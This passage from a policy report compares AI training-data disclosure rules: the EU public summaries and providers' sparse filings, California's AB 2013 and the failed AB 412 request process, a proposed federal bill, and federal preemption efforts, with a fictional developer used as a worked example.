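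The researchers scored each document against up to 242 questions about its transparency and its usefulness to people with rights in the data. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's file for Phi-4 got 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

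More summaries appeared just before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both are marked as first versions, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the previous December. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August and thought that 20 were missing. The lab is at Trinity College Dublin, and two of the January paper's three authors work there.

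In a later count, the AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Small European developers and publicly funded projects received most of the top grades. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta received higher than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. These grades don't measure legal compliance, because the researchers also deduct points when a provider leaves optional fields empty.

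IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 are on the list of missing summaries, although IBM got full marks for data in the 2025 transparency index. The lab that compiled the list may have overlooked some summaries, since it found several only by accident. A company can also be open about its data without filing the official form, and a completed form may reveal little.

As of August, the lab hadn't found any provider that listed the websites it crawled. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September, doesn't list them either. The form requires a list of domains, but OpenAI named categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It named Common Crawl as a source but didn't say which of the archive's many releases it used, so nobody can look up which pages they contained.

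OpenAI also avoided a direct answer on licensing. The form offers "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and described its partnerships. It ticked "no" for training on users' interactions with the model and "yes" for training on interactions with its other products, giving ChatGPT and Codex as examples. OpenAI may have meant that nobody had used GPT-6 Astra before it was trained, but a reader who saw only the "no" could easily conclude that the company doesn't train on chats.

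Even so, this summary is more informative than OpenAI's California page. It identifies one public dataset and names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as earlier models that generated synthetic data. It also gives about March 2013 as the start of the period for crawled data, whereas the California page gives about 2018 as the start of collection. Both dates could be right. The California date may refer only to OpenAI's own collecting, and someone else must have gathered the oldest material because OpenAI didn't exist in 2013.

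The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No provider appears to have been fined for an inadequate summary by early December. The missing domain lists will be an early test of the European approach, since the form clearly requires them and their absence is easy to spot.

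### AB 412 and the right to ask

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had proposed the failed registry of AI training on personal information, introduced AB 412 in February 2025. The Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains that AB 2013 gives a copyright owner only a high-level summary. To find out whether a developer used a particular work, the owner has to sue, which many artists can't afford.

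The bill's April 2025 version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), would have required developers to document every copyrighted work they knew they had used and to make reasonable efforts to identify the rest. They would have had seven days to answer a copyright owner's request. Amendments in June 2026 removed the duty to document works.

Under the final version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the process would have worked like this:

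1. The owner proves her identity and submits the registration number of her work through a form on the developer's website. The bill covered works registered with the US Copyright Office, along with some older sound recordings.
2. The developer searches its training datasets and other relevant records for exact or substantially similar copies, including cropped or resized ones.
3. Within 30 days, it sends her a list of her works that it found.
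4. If it doesn't answer, she can sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever is greater. Each late day counts as a separate violation.

A plaintiff would have had to warn the developer 30 days before suing, and the developer would have owed nothing if it answered in that time. If it ignored the warning and still had not answered 100 days after the deadline, it could have owed $100,000.

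The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed AB 412 because the information it demanded often doesn't exist. Mullin (2026) explained in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Software companies can register code without making it public, and someone who posts a poem on a forum may not indicate who owns it. A developer therefore can't check billions of web pages against the register. Mullin predicted that large companies would hire lawyers and some small ones would give up.

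He was writing on 4 June about a version that still required developers to document the works they had used, as the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) confirms. The amendments resolved much of his objection because developers no longer had to work out who owned each page. The owner would give them a registration number, and they would search only their own records.

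A registration number identifies an entry in a register but doesn't show the developer what the work looks like, and the bill let owners refuse to send a copy good enough for training. The title and a few sentences would probably be enough to find a novel in a dataset. To find an untitled photograph, the developer might need a small copy or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the image's distinctive features that stays nearly the same after cropping. The final text also didn't require developers to keep their datasets, so a developer that had deleted its data would have had little to search.

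Supporters argued that the process could help both developers and artists. The Concept Art Association wrote that developers could reassure artists whose work they hadn't used, and negotiate licenses with the others. Bauer-Kahan told a committee that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

Alajaji (2026), writing for EFF, replied that the many pending lawsuits prove copyright holders aren't powerless. That is a good answer for a publisher, but it doesn't help much if you're an illustrator who can't afford a lawyer. The lawsuits also show why information about training data matters. In a case against Anthropic, a judge found that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies wasn't, and the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Each author in the group was expected to get about $3,000 if her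 book was among the pirated ones.

A coalition of business groups warned that thousands of people could claim damages because anyone who comments on a web page owns the copyright in the comment, but the bill covers only registered works. The coalition's better argument was that federal copyright law might override the bill. Committee staff thought the bill didn't conflict with federal law's express limits on the states because it created no right equivalent to copyright. They were less sure whether a court would consider it an obstacle to federal law's general purposes.

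The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The bill then stalled for the rest of that year, which Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed as a victory. Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, the second by 12 to 0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The Legislature finished the two-year session's work on 31 August without a Senate vote on the bill, so supporters will need to introduce a new one.

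### Other American proposals

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives has introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which takes up the idea of Eshoo and Beyer's earlier bill. As Sokhansanj and Arnold describe it, the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for "high-impact" foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. Developers would have to provide information about where their data came from, how they trained the model and whether they collect data from its users.

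The bill would solve two of AB 2013's problems. The commission could define terms such as "data point" and revise them as the technology changed, and a student who fine-tunes a small model would probably fall outside the law. But nobody would know how much detail developers had to give until the commission wrote its rules. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

No other state appears to have enacted a close copy of AB 2013 by then either, although lawmakers in New York and Washington have introduced similar bills. Connecticut took a smaller step with its privacy law, which since July 2026 has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. These notices inform customers about the use of their own data, but not about the other data used to train a model.

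### One web crawl under four rules

A single dataset illustrates the practical differences. Quillfish, the fictional maker of lesson software, took 4.1 billion pages from Common Crawl and trained on 1.3 billion of them. Suppose one of the pages it kept is a short story on a small magazine's website, and the author has registered the story with the Copyright Office.

Under AB 2013, a careful summary would name Common Crawl and confirm that the data includes copyrighted works. If Quillfish instead copied the largest developers' wording, the author would read only that it had used public internet data, some of which "may" be protected.

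If Quillfish's model counts as general-purpose, the European rule would require the company to name and link to Common Crawl, because it is the only public text dataset Quillfish used. The company would also have to describe in general terms how it chose the pages. If the link led to a particular release, the author could search that release's index for the magazine's website and learn that the archive contained her story. She wouldn't learn whether Quillfish had kept it, since the company discarded about two-thirds of the pages. Quillfish wouldn't have to list domains, because it didn't crawl the web itself. If it had, it would have listed at most 1,000, and the magazine's would almost certainly not be among them.

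AB 412 would have let the author ask Quillfish directly and get an answer within 30 days, but it would have given the public no new information. The bill exempted models trained only on datasets that a third party offers free to the public, if the developer disclosed those datasets in its AB 2013 summary. Quillfish wouldn't have qualified because it also trained on licensed photographs and private conversations.

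The federal bill might require Quillfish to disclose that it used Common Crawl, but only if the Federal Trade Commission's rules called for that much detail and treated a small company's model as "high-impact".

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state laws, and some members have tried to override those on AI. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The ban expressly covered state documentation requirements, so it would almost certainly have suspended AB 2013. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill, and an attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defense bill failed in December.

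President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, as xAI says AB 2013 does. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

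The executive order doesn't mention AB 2013. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. As of early December 2026, the federal government doesn't appear to have sued over AB 2013, and the known challenge is xAI's. Neither an executive order nor inclusion on a Commerce Department list can repeal a state law.

The task force would also have some trouble finding an argument beyond the constitutional claims xAI is already making. The order suggests arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, but AB 2013 treats developers in California and elsewhere alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law with large effects on other states' pork farmers. A claim that AB 2013 conflicts with federal rules would require a federal rule on training data, which doesn't exist yet.

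Congress is a greater threat to AB 2013 than a constitutional challenge because it could override the law even if it is constitutional. In late September 2026, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom was still signing new state AI laws on September 30.

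| | AB 2013 | EU summary | AB 412 | Federal transparency bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Failed in August 2026 | Proposed |
| Who must disclose | Developers of public generative AI | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative models in commercial use | Developers of "high-impact" models |
| Main audience | Consumers | People with rights in the data | Owners of registered works | For the FTC to settle |
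| Detail | Twelve items, no format | Standard form with large public datasets and top domains | List of the owner's works found in the data | For the FTC to settle |
| Trade secrets | No exception, but only a "high-level" summary | Less detail for private sources | No exception, but the answer goes only to the owner | For the FTC to settle |
| Older models | Released since 2022 | Summary due by August 2027 | No release-date limit | For the FTC to settle |
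| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation, under a separate law | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day or actual losses, after a warning | FTC enforcement likely |
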